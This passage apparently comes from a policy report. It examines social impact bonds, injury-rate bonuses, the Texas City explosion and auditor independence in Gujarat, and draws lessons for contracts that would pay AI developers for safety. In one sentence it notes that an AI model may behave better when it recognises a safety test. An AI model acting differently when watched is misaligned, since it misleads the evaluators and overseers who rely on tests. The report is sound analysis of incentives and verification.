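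This is the best evidence that a social impact bond can improve on an ordinary contract, but the council changed the service at the same time as the contract. Caseworkers got new training and a £250,000 fund for one-off purchases to help clients. Mental health specialists supported them, and a new organisation coordinated the charities and tracked their results in a shared database. Any of these changes could have helped people find work even without payments for outcomes. The clients being compared also came from different periods, and matching them on their personal histories can't fully remove the effects of changes in the job market or the benefits system.

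Anastasiu and colleagues put the cost per person at £3,236 under the new contract, compared with £4,856 under the old one. The total cost rose from £17.8 million to £23.2 million, but the new contract covered about twice as many people. Average caseloads also rose. If the charities could have taken on more clients under the old contract, some of the saving per person would have been possible without a bond.

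The employment projects seemed better suited to a test. The Mental Health and Employment Partnership pays for a method called Individual Placement and Support, in which specialists first find people with mental illness an ordinary job, then train and support them in it. The method has detailed rules, and many British health services provide it under ordinary contracts, so an evaluator could have compared two services that differed mainly in how the provider was paid. But the researchers couldn't get the data from the conventionally funded sites.

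They looked instead at whether people did better where the outcome payments were larger. Each additional £1,000 of payment was associated with a roughly 20% higher likelihood of success, and clients also found work sooner. This is consistent with larger payments improving results, but the payments weren't set at random, and a site with larger payments might also have had a better team or more local jobs. The comparison could also understate the effect of larger payments if outcome payers offered more for clients who were harder to place. The researchers thought they needed more data before using the result to make predictions.

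In the Trailblazers programme, the Department of Health in England funded nine health and social care projects to develop social impact bonds, and five launched one. *Evaluation of the Social Impact Bond Trailblazers in Health and Social Care* (Fraser and colleagues, 2018) compared these projects, mostly through interviews, with similar services under other kinds of contract. It found no clear evidence that the bonds led to better outcomes. The evaluation had so little usable data on outcomes that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence that the bonds made no difference. But it also doesn't support the larger claims that advocates were making for the bonds at the time.

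### Better management or better incentives?

If social impact bonds do improve services, the main reason may be closer oversight rather than the financial incentive. A bond usually brings in somebody whose job is to watch the results and push for changes. Ronicle and colleagues concluded that this was the most convincing benefit of the contracts they studied. In the better projects, an experienced manager regularly reviewed the data, compared the project with others and acted quickly when something was going wrong, by changing the service or replacing the people in charge.

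The Life Chances Fund's participants describe something similar. In 2023 and 2024, Elaine De Gruyter and her colleagues invited 247 people from the organisations involved to take a survey, and 94 responded. Asked how often they used performance data for day-to-day decisions, 88% of those who answered said weekly or more often. Most of the charities said that measuring performance had improved their decisions. These are the opinions of people who had spent years on the projects, and those who replied may have been the most enthusiastic. Still, it's plausible that a small charity would gain a lot from its first good database and a manager with time to study it.

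An ordinary grant could pay for both of these. In the lottery programme, Ronicle and colleagues found that performance management worked equally well whether a charity did it internally or hired an outside firm, as long as skilled people had enough time for it. The costs of running the contracts, including the investors' return, were about 18% of project budgets, although projects differed in what they counted. On a £1 million budget, that is £180,000, which would pay for several years of a good manager's time at a small charity.

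Many local authorities seem to have drawn this conclusion, or at least acted as if they had. Five of the nine sets of projects that Ronicle and colleagues studied in depth continued in some form after the lottery money ran out, but only two continued under outcomes contracts. Most people in De Gruyter's survey also expected their service to continue without an outcomes contract. As she notes, this could mean that they preferred ordinary funding, or that the bond was no longer needed because it had already shown that the service was worth paying for. Council budgets were also very tight, which would make councils less willing to use contracts that took extra staff time to manage.

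There is some evidence on the other side. In the employment projects, the staff who worked with clients often didn't know about the outcome payments and said they wanted to help people regardless. The payments influenced the intermediary, Social Finance, which also had to answer to investors and protect its reputation. Its managers responded to the financial pressure by giving staff achievable targets, useful data and encouragement. Anastasiu and colleagues describe the managers as coaches instead of referees, and suggest that this arrangement kept the payments from undermining the staff's own motivation.

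The intermediary also changed its behaviour when a project could earn it no more money. The contracts capped how much it could earn from each project, often by the year. Once a project reached its cap, the managers spent more of their time on projects that could still earn payments, so some charities that had done well got less help. The outcome payers surely didn't want this, but it's some of the clearest evidence in the evaluation that the payments changed anyone's behaviour. It also suggests that good management and financial incentives aren't entirely separate explanations. A grant can pay for a performance manager, but the manager has more reason to keep asking awkward questions if their employer loses money on bad results.

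A government could separate the two by funding the same service in many areas, with the same budget for data and management in each, and choosing at random which areas to pay by results. None of the British evaluations comes close to this. For Peterborough, the Ministry of Justice calculated that a group of 1,000 men, with more than 9,000 for comparison, was large enough to detect a 10% fall in reconvictions. If paying by results reduced reconvictions by a further 2.5%, that would be a worthwhile gain, but detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many people. The trial would need roughly 16,000 men in the areas with outcome payments, and many more in the others. Most social impact bonds have had a few hundred or a few thousand clients.

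This record offers only limited encouragement to a government considering paying AI developers for safety. The bonds' most consistent benefit has been better data and closer management at charities that were short of both. A large AI company already has plenty of data and managers, so it would probably gain less. In the employment projects, however, the incentive influenced the organisation that held the contract and could redirect staff and attention. At an AI company, executives make those decisions. A contract that paid them for safety results might change how many people they assign to safety work, even if the researchers never thought about the money. The payment caps are a warning, though, because executives could move those people elsewhere as soon as safety work stopped earning money.

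## How have payment measures been gamed?

In most of the documented failures, the parties agreed on a measure that rewarded something easy, or something that would have happened anyway, and the payer then paid what the contract required. Few involved cheating, so an auditor looking for false figures would usually find nothing wrong. The closest precedents for paying for safety are employers' bonuses for low injury rates. Workers may hide injuries to earn these bonuses, and even accurate injury figures can draw attention away from a greater danger.

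### An inflated forecast in Utah

In 2013, Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to lend $7 million to expand preschool for low-income children in and around Salt Lake City. Each child took a picture vocabulary test on entry. Children who scored 70 or less, as about 3% of the general population do, went into a high-risk group. For each year up to sixth grade, the lenders would be paid only for children in this group who stayed out of special education.

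The first intake of 595 children included 110 four-year-olds in the high-risk group, only one of whom needed special education in kindergarten, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *Social impact bonds for early childhood education in Utah*. *Investing in Our Future*, by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, puts the payment for each child in this intake who stayed out of special education at about $2,477, which is 95% of the extra $2,607 a year that Utah provided for a child in special education. Wood (2015), in *Preschool Paying Off for Goldman Sachs and Utah Kids*, reported a first cheque of $267,000. That is the payment for about 108 children, one fewer than the 109 who stayed out of special education.

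Paying for almost every child makes sense only if almost every child would otherwise have needed special education. The evidence for that forecast was weak. According to Crim, the president of United Way of Salt Lake, the charity that acted as intermediary, it came from an earlier study of 737 low-income preschoolers. Of these, 238 had very low scores on the test, and only 11 of them had used special education by third grade. The project's designers credited the preschool with keeping the other 227 out. But every child in the study had attended the preschool, so nobody knew how many of the low scorers would have needed special education without it.

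The Centre for Public Impact also reports criticism in the *New York Times* that even well-funded preschool prevents at most about half of special education placements. The table applies that limit to the first year's payment.

| Assumption | Placements prevented | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all the high-risk children were heading for special education, and preschool kept them out | 108 | $267,000 |
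| All 110 were heading for special education, and preschool prevented half of the placements | 55 | $136,000 |
| Preschool prevented half of the placements, and one child still needed special education | 1 | $2,500 |

The $136,000 figure can't be right, because if it were, 55 children would have been in special education, and only one was. If preschool halves the number of placements and one child still needed special education, only about two of the 110 would have needed it without preschool. Such a low count could be partly luck, but even allowing for that, a reasonable upper estimate is five or six prevented placements, worth about $14,000, or roughly a twentieth of what the investors received.

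Measuring results in kindergarten also makes the programme look better, since schools place more children in special education in later grades. From third grade on, the high-risk group's placement rate was similar to the rate for all low-income children in Utah. The preschool may have brought very vulnerable children up to the average for their income group, or the test may have labelled many ordinary low-income children as high-risk. *Investing for "Impact" or Investing for Profit* (Carnoy and Marachi, 2020) reports criticism that the test overstated the risk for children who didn't yet speak English, many of whom learned it over the next few years.

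Dubno and colleagues defend the forecast with a study of different children, though they advise caution in making the comparison. In that study, 74% of children with very low language scores were in special education at some point between about second and fourth grade, but so were 34% of those with higher scores, which suggests an unusual sample. The Utah contract also excluded some of the children most likely to need special education from the payment calculation. If a parent or teacher suspected a disability during preschool and an assessment confirmed it, the child kept the preschool place but no longer counted toward the payments.

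None of this shows that anybody manipulated the results. Before the first payment, Education Week (2013) reported that some experts worried the school district might change its policies to increase the investors' returns. But teachers would have needed to know which children were high-risk to keep them out of special education for the money, and only the evaluator knew.

The contract was badly drafted, and the people negotiating it had little reason to fix it. They wanted more preschool places, and Dubno and colleagues describe the financial model as a tool for getting them. United Way was the intermediary and also the main outcome payer for the first group of children. According to Invest in Results, an account sympathetic to the project, the partners chose special education as the measure partly because it was easy to quantify.

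State law limited the damage by capping the investors' returns on the later groups of children at between 6.4% and 7.3% a year, and payments for the second and third groups stopped once the investors had earned that much. Carnoy and Marachi ask whether governments in such deals are just borrowing at high interest rates, which seems a fair description of the Utah deal.

An AI developer could exploit the same error more deliberately. If a payer rewarded it for each harmful incident it prevented, the developer could forecast 110 incidents, report one, and claim payment for preventing 109. A realistic forecast might have been two, but the developer would know far more than the payer about how many incidents to expect.

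### Easy targets

Critics of social impact bonds predict that investors will push for easy targets. Thorne and Dreux Frotté, in *Education Impact Bonds*, examined 361 targets from 120 bonds that paid at least partly for education or training. They placed each target on a chain leading from the service to its ultimate goal. In a Colorado project that trains teachers, for example, completing the course is an output, getting a licence is an early outcome, and staying in the district for three years is a later outcome. Of the 361 targets, 62% were later outcomes, 26% were early outcomes and 12% were outputs.

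Prices follow the same pattern. Of the 34 bonds with public information on payments, 91% offered more for later outcomes than for earlier ones. But 26 of those bonds shared just seven rate cards, so the sample reflects only about 15 separate pricing decisions. Outside the rich countries of the OECD, only 42% of the targets were later outcomes.

This is reasonable evidence against the claim that the bonds mostly pay for activity. It is weaker evidence that the targets were hard to reach, because a result can come late in the chain and still be almost certain to happen. Under this method, staying out of special education in Utah would probably count as an ambitious target. How often similar people reach the target without the programme is a better guide to difficulty, but Thorne and Dreux Frotté didn't set out to measure that.

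A South African preschool bond comes closer to what the critics describe. Only 10% of its payments depended on what children learned. Most of the rest depended on recruitment and attendance, and the charity running the service could expect to hit those targets given its strong record. In an Indian bond for girls' education, learning accounted for 80% of the payments. The South African payers could read the weights in the contract, so the design was weak but not deceptive. Sustainability-linked loans have drawn similar complaints about weak targets.

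### Choosing the easiest clients

Cherry-picking can make a programme look better while it does less good. In a hypothetical job programme, the payer gives a contractor £4,000 for each client in work after six months, and helping each client costs £1,500.

| | Recently laid off | Long-term sick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of work without help | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of work with help | 65% | 20% |
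| Average payment per client | £2,600 | £800 |
| Contractor's profit or loss per client | +£1,100 | −£700 |
| Extra people in work per 100 clients | 5 | 15 |

The contractor does three times as much good with the long-term sick but loses money on every one of them. It could make a profit only if the payer offered more than £7,500 for each of them who found work. Even then, the contractor could look for the healthiest people in that group.

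Between 2011 and 2017, the UK's Work Programme paid contractors to get unemployed people into lasting jobs, with higher fees for groups that were harder to place. Its official evaluators still found that some advisers concentrated on the clients who seemed most ready for work. The advisers did this deliberately, though some may have thought it a sensible use of limited time.

The same behaviour is possible in education bonds. Thorne and Dreux Frotté found that 86% of the targets were pass/fail, such as whether a student gets a qualification, and only 8% counted how often something happened across a whole group. Pass/fail payments can encourage a provider to concentrate on people near the threshold and neglect those far below it. Thorne and Dreux Frotté studied only the design of the contracts, not whether anyone exploited them.

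Who chooses the clients may matter more than whether the measure is pass/fail or covers a whole group. Utah's measure was pass/fail, but the schools couldn't favour the high-risk children most likely to succeed without knowing who was in the group. A whole-group measure can still reward cherry-picking if the provider decides who joins the group, which the Peterborough charities couldn't do.

In the English lottery programme, Ronicle and colleagues found very little evidence of cherry-picking or other perverse incentives. This may be partly because the projects enrolled, on average, only 75% of the people they had planned for, and a charity short of referrals has little reason to turn anyone away. In some projects the clients also had greater needs than expected, which is the opposite of what cherry-picking would produce.

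The people involved also had motives other than money. Most providers were charities, and most investors were charitable organisations or companies' social responsibility arms. Some investors saw their loans as close to repayable grants, and even those who lost money were mostly satisfied with what the projects had done.

The financial incentives were often weak, too. In about half of the projects that Ronicle and colleagues studied in depth, investors bore all the financial risk. Managers often deliberately kept front-line staff away from the payment details. Where charities carried some of the risk, the evaluators mostly describe financial strain. Two of the four original providers left Ways to Wellness, a health project, because their income depended on results. They might have stayed if they could have made the contract financially viable by choosing easier clients.

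Cherry-picking may also have happened unnoticed. To detect it, an evaluator would need records of the people each project turned away and some idea of how they would have done. Few projects had anything like this, and only Ways to Wellness measured its outcomes rigorously. Ronicle and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes saw no unfairness in who received help because they lacked the evidence to judge.

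Small amounts of cherry-picking could therefore have gone unseen, but it is unlikely to have been widespread, because clients were scarce and had high needs. The charities' motives and their protection from losses probably both helped prevent it, though the evaluation doesn't show how much each contributed. Neither would apply to an AI developer that kept the payments itself. Such a developer would be more like a Work Programme contractor, and might cherry-pick by entering its most cautious model in the contract and leaving out a riskier one.

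### Self-reported results

Reconnections, an English project to reduce loneliness, was paid based only on how lonely its clients said they felt. The people involved eventually concluded that this measure was unreliable and didn't capture the project's real effect. Clients might understate their loneliness to someone who had been visiting them for months, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a safety test. People may also join such a project when they are loneliest, in which case many would later report some improvement even without help.

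There is no sign that anyone inflated the scores. The project fell well short of its targets and its investors lost money, so any coaching of clients by staff was not very successful. The fault was in the choice of measure. Ronicle and colleagues recommend pairing self-reports with a measure that is harder to influence, as Ways to Wellness did by combining a wellbeing questionnaire with the cost of clients' hospital care.

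Carnoy and Marachi repeat a more troubling story from Massachusetts. An investment bank reportedly kept calling a caseworker on a pay-for-success project because it wanted the figures to come out in its favour. If true, this is a rare example of an investor openly trying to influence a result. But the account is second-hand, and they don't report whether the caseworker changed anything. Such pressure would be most dangerous where payments depend on caseworkers' own records, as they might when a state pays for each young person who attends enough meetings.

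### Injury bonuses and the Texas City explosion

Many employers already pay for safety results. GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) estimated from a national survey that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injury or illness. A worker might get $100 for a year without a reported injury. Employers usually learn of an injury from the injured worker, so workers can earn the bonus by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. When the bonus goes to a whole team, a worker who reports a sprained wrist may cost their colleagues the bonus.

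Experts and industry officials told GAO that injury-based bonuses might discourage workers from reporting injuries. GAO found only two studies that tested this, and neither found a relationship between the bonuses and reporting. Unreported injuries are hard to count, so the effect is still plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Other policies could also discourage reporting. More than half of the manufacturers tested workers for drugs and alcohol after an incident, and almost 70% disciplined them for unsafe behaviour.

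Companies have their own reasons to record few injuries. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses injury records to choose which sites to inspect. It also exempts some employers from routine inspections if they have exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates. One of its exemption programmes bars members from paying bonuses for low injury rates, which suggests officials took the risk of under-reporting seriously.

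BP paid bonuses for low injury and illness rates to workers at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP then set up and paid for an outside inquiry led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, called the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007).

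The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which mostly means preventing slips, trips and falls, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had made real progress on personal safety. But the panel found, as Izundu reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

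This could happen even if every injury was reported, because preventing falls lowers the injury rate within months, while neglecting a pressure system may not affect it for years. It is an especially dangerous form of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem because neglecting the pressure system can do so much more harm. However, the findings don't show that the bonuses caused the explosion. BP's managers were relying on the same figures to judge the refineries, and they might have made the same mistake without the bonuses.

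Warnings about the larger danger could also go unreported or unheeded. GAO notes that the Baker panel found workers who feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, thought BP's executives and directors either didn't get process safety audits and risk information or failed to respond to them, according to Claims Journal (2007). EHS Today's *CSB* reports that the Board also concluded that the regulator, OSHA, had paid less attention to other dangers because it focused on sites with high injury rates.

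A contract that paid an AI developer for having fewer reported incidents could go wrong in both ways. Staff would have a reason to classify a borderline event as too minor to report. Most of the incidents they did count would probably be common and fairly small, such as offensive replies or wrong medical advice. Reducing these would be worthwhile, but would give little evidence about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. If the count fell every quarter, the company's directors might well believe the model was becoming safer in general.

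A payer could instead reward people for reporting problems. GAO estimated that 14% of manufacturers rewarded safe behaviour, for example with gift cards for workers who pointed out hazards or suggested improvements. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to improve its incident reporting and use new safety indicators. An AI developer could similarly earn money for each near miss it disclosed and fixed. But it could also report trivial faults to earn more, so someone outside the company would have to decide which reports to pay for.

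## How are outcomes verified, and who pays the verifier?

A verifier has to find out what happened and how much of it the programme caused. The first task is mostly record-keeping, but the second requires estimating what would have happened without the programme. The method chosen for that estimate can change the payment more than anything the charity does. The verifier must also be free to report bad results, which is harder if the organisation it checks can hire and fire it.

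### Four methods and four payments

Suppose a charity trains 1,000 people leaving prison, and 400 of them have jobs a year later. The city has agreed to pay investors $5,000 for each job that the training produced. The verifier could use any of four methods to decide how many of the 400 jobs to credit to the training.

| Method | Comparison group | In work without the training, per 1,000 | Jobs credited to the training | Payment |
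| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting results | None | 0 (assumed) | 400 | $2,000,000 |
| Comparing with the past | People who left the same prison two years earlier | 300 | 100 | $500,000 |
| Comparing with a matched group | Similar people leaving other prisons this year | 340 | 60 | $300,000 |
| Random assignment | Applicants who lost a lottery for places | 370 | 30 | $150,000 |

The simple count credits the charity with every job, including jobs people would have found anyway. A comparison with the past removes many of these, but it also credits the charity with this year's rise in hiring. A comparison with the matched group avoids this because both groups face the same job market. However, everyone on the course chose to apply, so they may be keener to work than people with similar ages and criminal records who didn't. A lottery among applicants solves this problem because the winners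 and losers are equally keen on average.

The city pays the charity over 90% less under the last method than under the first, for the same work. The errors can also count against the charity, since a comparison with the past could make a good course look useless in a recession.

A city could also count every job and pay less for each one. If it knew that 370 of the 400 people would have found work anyway, it could offer $375 per job and pay the same $150,000. But it would have to forecast that number in advance, and the Utah preschool contract shows how expensive a bad forecast can be. The lower price also weakens the incentive, since one more job would earn the investors $375 instead of $5,000.

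Random assignment removes the bias, but chance can still affect the result. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% range around those 30 extra jobs runs from about 13 fewer jobs to 73 more. Because that range includes zero, the investors get nothing if the contract pays only for statistically significant results. Even if the training really does produce 30 extra jobs per 1,000 people, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 28% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 4,100 people in each group.

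### Which methods contracts use

Most English contracts have stayed near the top of the table. In the lottery programme, only Ways to Wellness rigorously measured how many of its outcomes the service had caused. The lack of such measurement elsewhere was partly a side effect of local control. Charities and intermediaries designed most of the projects studied in depth, and Ronicle and colleagues report that local officials often couldn't explain why a contract had a particular feature when evaluators asked them.

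American contracts have used all four methods, but they have kept strict evaluation more often. Utah counted children, Rikers Island used adolescents from earlier years as a comparison, and Denver and South Carolina assigned people by lottery. A Chicago preschool project used a comparison group of children who hadn't attended preschool. Critics pointed out that this was weaker than a randomised trial, because parents who sign up for preschool may well differ from parents who don't. By 2017 the project had paid investors about $1.4 million for its first two groups of children, according to Kean, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Process Study of the U.S. Department of Labor’s “Pay for Success” Pilots*.

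Ronicle and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons for the difference between the countries. Strict evaluation is more common in American social policy generally, and American foundations have often taken on the financial risk that British contracts pass to charities. For example, in a Massachusetts project, foundations gave about $5.5 million without expecting to get it back for themselves, and Goldman Sachs was to be repaid first. A bank with this protection can more easily accept a test that the project might fail through bad luck.

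Cost is one reason to avoid a trial. Investors put an average of only £540,000 into each English lottery project, too little to justify a trial with thousands of people. Defenders of the Utah project also cited the difficulty and ethics of finding a control group, and said that earlier studies had given consistent results. Delay is another reason, because investors' money is tied up until the verifier has followed people long enough to see a result.

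There is less direct evidence that investors dislike uncertain tests, though the 28% figure above suggests why they would. *CBO Evaluation*, a 2020 progress report on the lottery programme by the consultancies Ecorys and ATQ, describes the conditions that suit a textbook social impact bond. A rigorous evaluation must be possible, and the service must be innovative but already well enough proven for investors to back it. Most projects can't meet all the conditions. The consultancies add that the people involved didn't always think the textbook features were important or desirable, so some of them may not have wanted a strict test.

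### Random assignment in Massachusetts and New York

In 2013, the US Department of Labor awarded grants of about $12 million each to Massachusetts and New York for pay-for-success projects with people leaving prison or on probation. The money would reimburse the states for results. The department required a randomised trial or a credible substitute, and both states chose a trial.

The Massachusetts provider was Roca, a charity that works with high-risk young men for up to four years. New York used the Center for Employment Opportunities (CEO), which offers four to six months of training, temporary work and help finding a job. Advisers from Harvard calculated that both trials would be too small to detect the required effects reliably, so each state planned a second phase with its own money.

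Random assignment changed how Roca found its clients. Its staff used to drive around neighbourhoods in a van and knock on doors. For the trial, public agencies sent lists of young men who seemed eligible, the evaluator assigned them at random, and Roca had to find the men assigned to it. Their contact details were often out of date. Roca's staff estimated that they couldn't locate about a third of the men who never enrolled. Others were back in prison, lived outside the area or didn't want to join. Nobody could check whether a man was willing until after he had been assigned.

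The planners had expected 71% of the men assigned to Roca to enrol, but only 32% did, and 5% of the control group joined on their own. This was a serious problem because the main analysis compared everyone assigned to Roca with everyone in the control group, whether or not they took part. If Roca had cut each participant's time behind bars by 100 days, the difference between the two groups would have been only about 27 days. Detecting a difference that small takes about seven times as many people as would have been needed if 71% of the men assigned to Roca, and none of the control group, had enrolled.

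The partners raised the age limit from 22 to 24, brought in six more agencies to refer people, and gave Roca 90 days instead of 60 to find each man. Referrals still fell short for three quarters in a row, which gave the investors the right to call in their loans. The investors chose to continue, and a foundation paid for a longer enrolment period.

New York met its enrolment target partly because CEO's staff brought free travel passes to their first meetings with parolees and the state added more parole offices.

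| | Massachusetts | New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to the programme | 748 | 1,502 |
| Assigned to the control group | 243 | 855 |
| Share of the programme group that enrolled | 32% | 71% |
| Target for days in jail or prison | At least 100 fewer | At least 8% fewer |
| Result | No significant difference | 232.5 days, against 229.5 in the control group |
| Target for employment | A statistically significant gain | 5 percentage points higher |
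| Result | No significant difference | 17.6% in work, against 16.8% |
| Labor Department's payment for results | Nothing | Nothing |

Neither state asked for money because neither had reached its targets. Both went on to the second phase, and several partners told Kean and colleagues that they considered the first results interim.

That is a reasonable view of the Massachusetts result. Roca's programme lasts four years, but the evaluator had followed the men for less than two on average. The New York result is harder to dismiss, because the trial was larger, the programme was much shorter, and an earlier trial had found that CEO helped high-risk people who had recently left prison. One possible explanation is that 45% of the people assigned to CEO had their parole revoked during the study, which sent them back to prison and cut short any help they were getting.

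Random assignment also doesn't protect a contract from a badly chosen measure. New York counted employment only in the fourth quarter after release. CEO's staff paid special attention to participants around that quarter, and some felt that the measure had shifted their focus from lasting jobs to first placements. A brief rise in employment timed for that quarter would look like a real effect of the programme in a trial, though in this case employment hardly rose.

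The trials also interfered with good management, the most consistent benefit of the British contracts. Some partners wanted regular performance data so they could fix problems as they arose, but the Harvard advisers warned against changing the project in response to early data because this could spoil the evaluation.

Both contracts let the evaluator switch to a weaker comparison if the treatment and control groups' enrolment rates differed by less than 30 percentage points. This could happen if too few people in the treatment group took up the service or too many in the control group did. In New York, the weaker comparison matched participants with people released before the project started. Kean and colleagues report that both trials cleared the threshold, but their figures leave this in doubt. The Massachusetts rates are only 27 points apart. For New York, they report a gap of 43 points,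 but also that 431 of the 855 people in the control group attended a CEO orientation, which would make the gap about 21 points. The two methods could easily have led to different payments, so an outcome payer would want someone to settle the discrepancy.

That job would naturally fall to the validator each state hired. In Massachusetts, Public Consulting Group checked the evaluator's data files and code, but not whether the random assignment had gone as planned. It learned of the enrolment problems only from the data and quarterly meetings. New York's validator, Mike Puma Associates, visited the sites, interviewed staff and wrote a 20-page report, but the state never gave it access to the data. Each firm certified the results without seeing evidence that an auditor would normally want.

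The validators also depended on organisations with an interest in the result. Each state paid its own validator and would have received federal money for good results. New York's evaluator was even closer to the state, as the research office of its corrections department. There is no sign that this affected the findings, which disappointed everyone involved. But Kean and colleagues point out that the evaluators made several technical choices that could have changed the estimates, and that the partners might have disputed those choices if the results had been close to the targets.

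### Auditors hired by the factories they audit

The clearest evidence on what happens when a company pays its own verifier comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm that they choose and pay. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, most of which made textiles.

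Under the ordinary system, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Factories paid only about $480 for an audit, while the measurements and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors skipped readings even though they had to visit three times a year and renew their certification every two years, and they could lose it for filing false reports.

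The researchers chose about half of the factories at random for a new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't replace it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
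4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The colleges also re-checked some of the factories under the ordinary system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the two sets of auditors. For airborne particles, the ordinary auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

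| Particle readings just below the limit | Ordinary system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories they audited under the new system, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors.

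The factories then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. Air pollution hardly changed. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because other samples from the same factories were also very dirty.

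The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore much more likely to bring a severe penalty for a very dirty factory than for one slightly over the limit. More accurate audits would probably have changed little if the regulator had ignored them.

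### Credit ratings and the same conflict

Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict when the companies whose bonds they rate pay them, because an agency that gives a low rating risks losing the customer. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of bundled debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

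Neither study was an experiment, and neither measured the truth as directly as a pollution sample does. A few large agencies should also have more to lose from a bad reputation than a small audit firm in Gujarat. But Duflo and colleagues argue from recent American history that reputation isn't enough without regulation.

Reforms have mostly let companies keep choosing who audits or rates them. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a new overseer for American company auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but this didn't become law. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to charge for their work upfront. That should make it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad rating, but the issuer can still go to another agency next time. A sustainability-linked borrower that chooses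 its own reviewer can also switch to another one.

### Assignment, pay, re-checks and data

The Gujarat experiment provides much stronger evidence for the whole package of changes than for any single change, because there were too few factories to test each one separately. The best evidence for a single change concerns the auditors' bonuses for accuracy. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar jump at the other factories. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, and something else could have changed at the same time.

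There is also tentative evidence that re-checks help. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported more accurately when the colleges had recently re-checked one of their clients, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

The case for combining the changes rests mostly on common sense. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories choose the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, whatever the re-checks find. Assigning auditors at random doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

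The re-checkers in Gujarat could enter factories and take their own samples, but the validator in New York's pilot couldn't see the data it was certifying. None of this evidence shows how much more an auditor finds with full access, but a validator who sees only a summary has little chance of catching an error in the underlying records.

Independent auditing wasn't especially expensive in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at about $1,300 per factory, including the extra auditing and some of the factories' spending on cleaner equipment. They estimate the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, but warn that both figures are rough. Kean and colleagues didn't measure the cost of the American trials. Officials in both states said the projects took a lot of staff time, and New York's research office struggled to give its partners timely feedback. Checking a chimney reading takes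 much less work than estimating what would have happened to 2,000 former prisoners without the program.

A payer could apply most of the Gujarat system to audits of AI developers by choosing the auditor, paying a fixed fee from a common fund, and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. Frequent rotation might be a mistake, because an auditor could need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. The second team would need to come from an organization that doesn't hope to sell services to the developers. The engineering colleges had no such interest, because their certification meant they would never audit these factories themselves.

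Measuring whether a contract caused a safety result would be harder. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a payer would learn very little by offering a contract to a random half of them. A developer could instead turn on a new safeguard for a random half of its users, and the verifier could then compare millions of people. That would show whether the safeguard worked, but not whether the developer would have introduced it without the contract.

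## Do sustainability-linked loans change borrowers' behaviour?

Sustainability-linked loans probably don't change borrowers' behaviour much. Most researchers have found that companies' environmental and social records stay about the same after they sign one, and some get worse. Many of these companies had good records beforehand, so they could meet a modest target without changing anything. The loans are hard to study because many of the contracts are secret and the usual evidence is a rating, which is a poor measure of harm.

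### Companies' records after the loan

Kim and colleagues examined 1,831 sustainability-linked loans, worth $989 billion, that companies around the world took out between 2016 and 2021. They searched a loan database, news articles and company reports for the terms of each loan. For 37% of the loans, they couldn't find out what the interest rate depended on. They classed the rest as transparent, which only means that somebody had publicly named a measure, such as carbon emissions. Only 34% of the transparent loans had a published target, 22% a published discount and 15% a published penalty.

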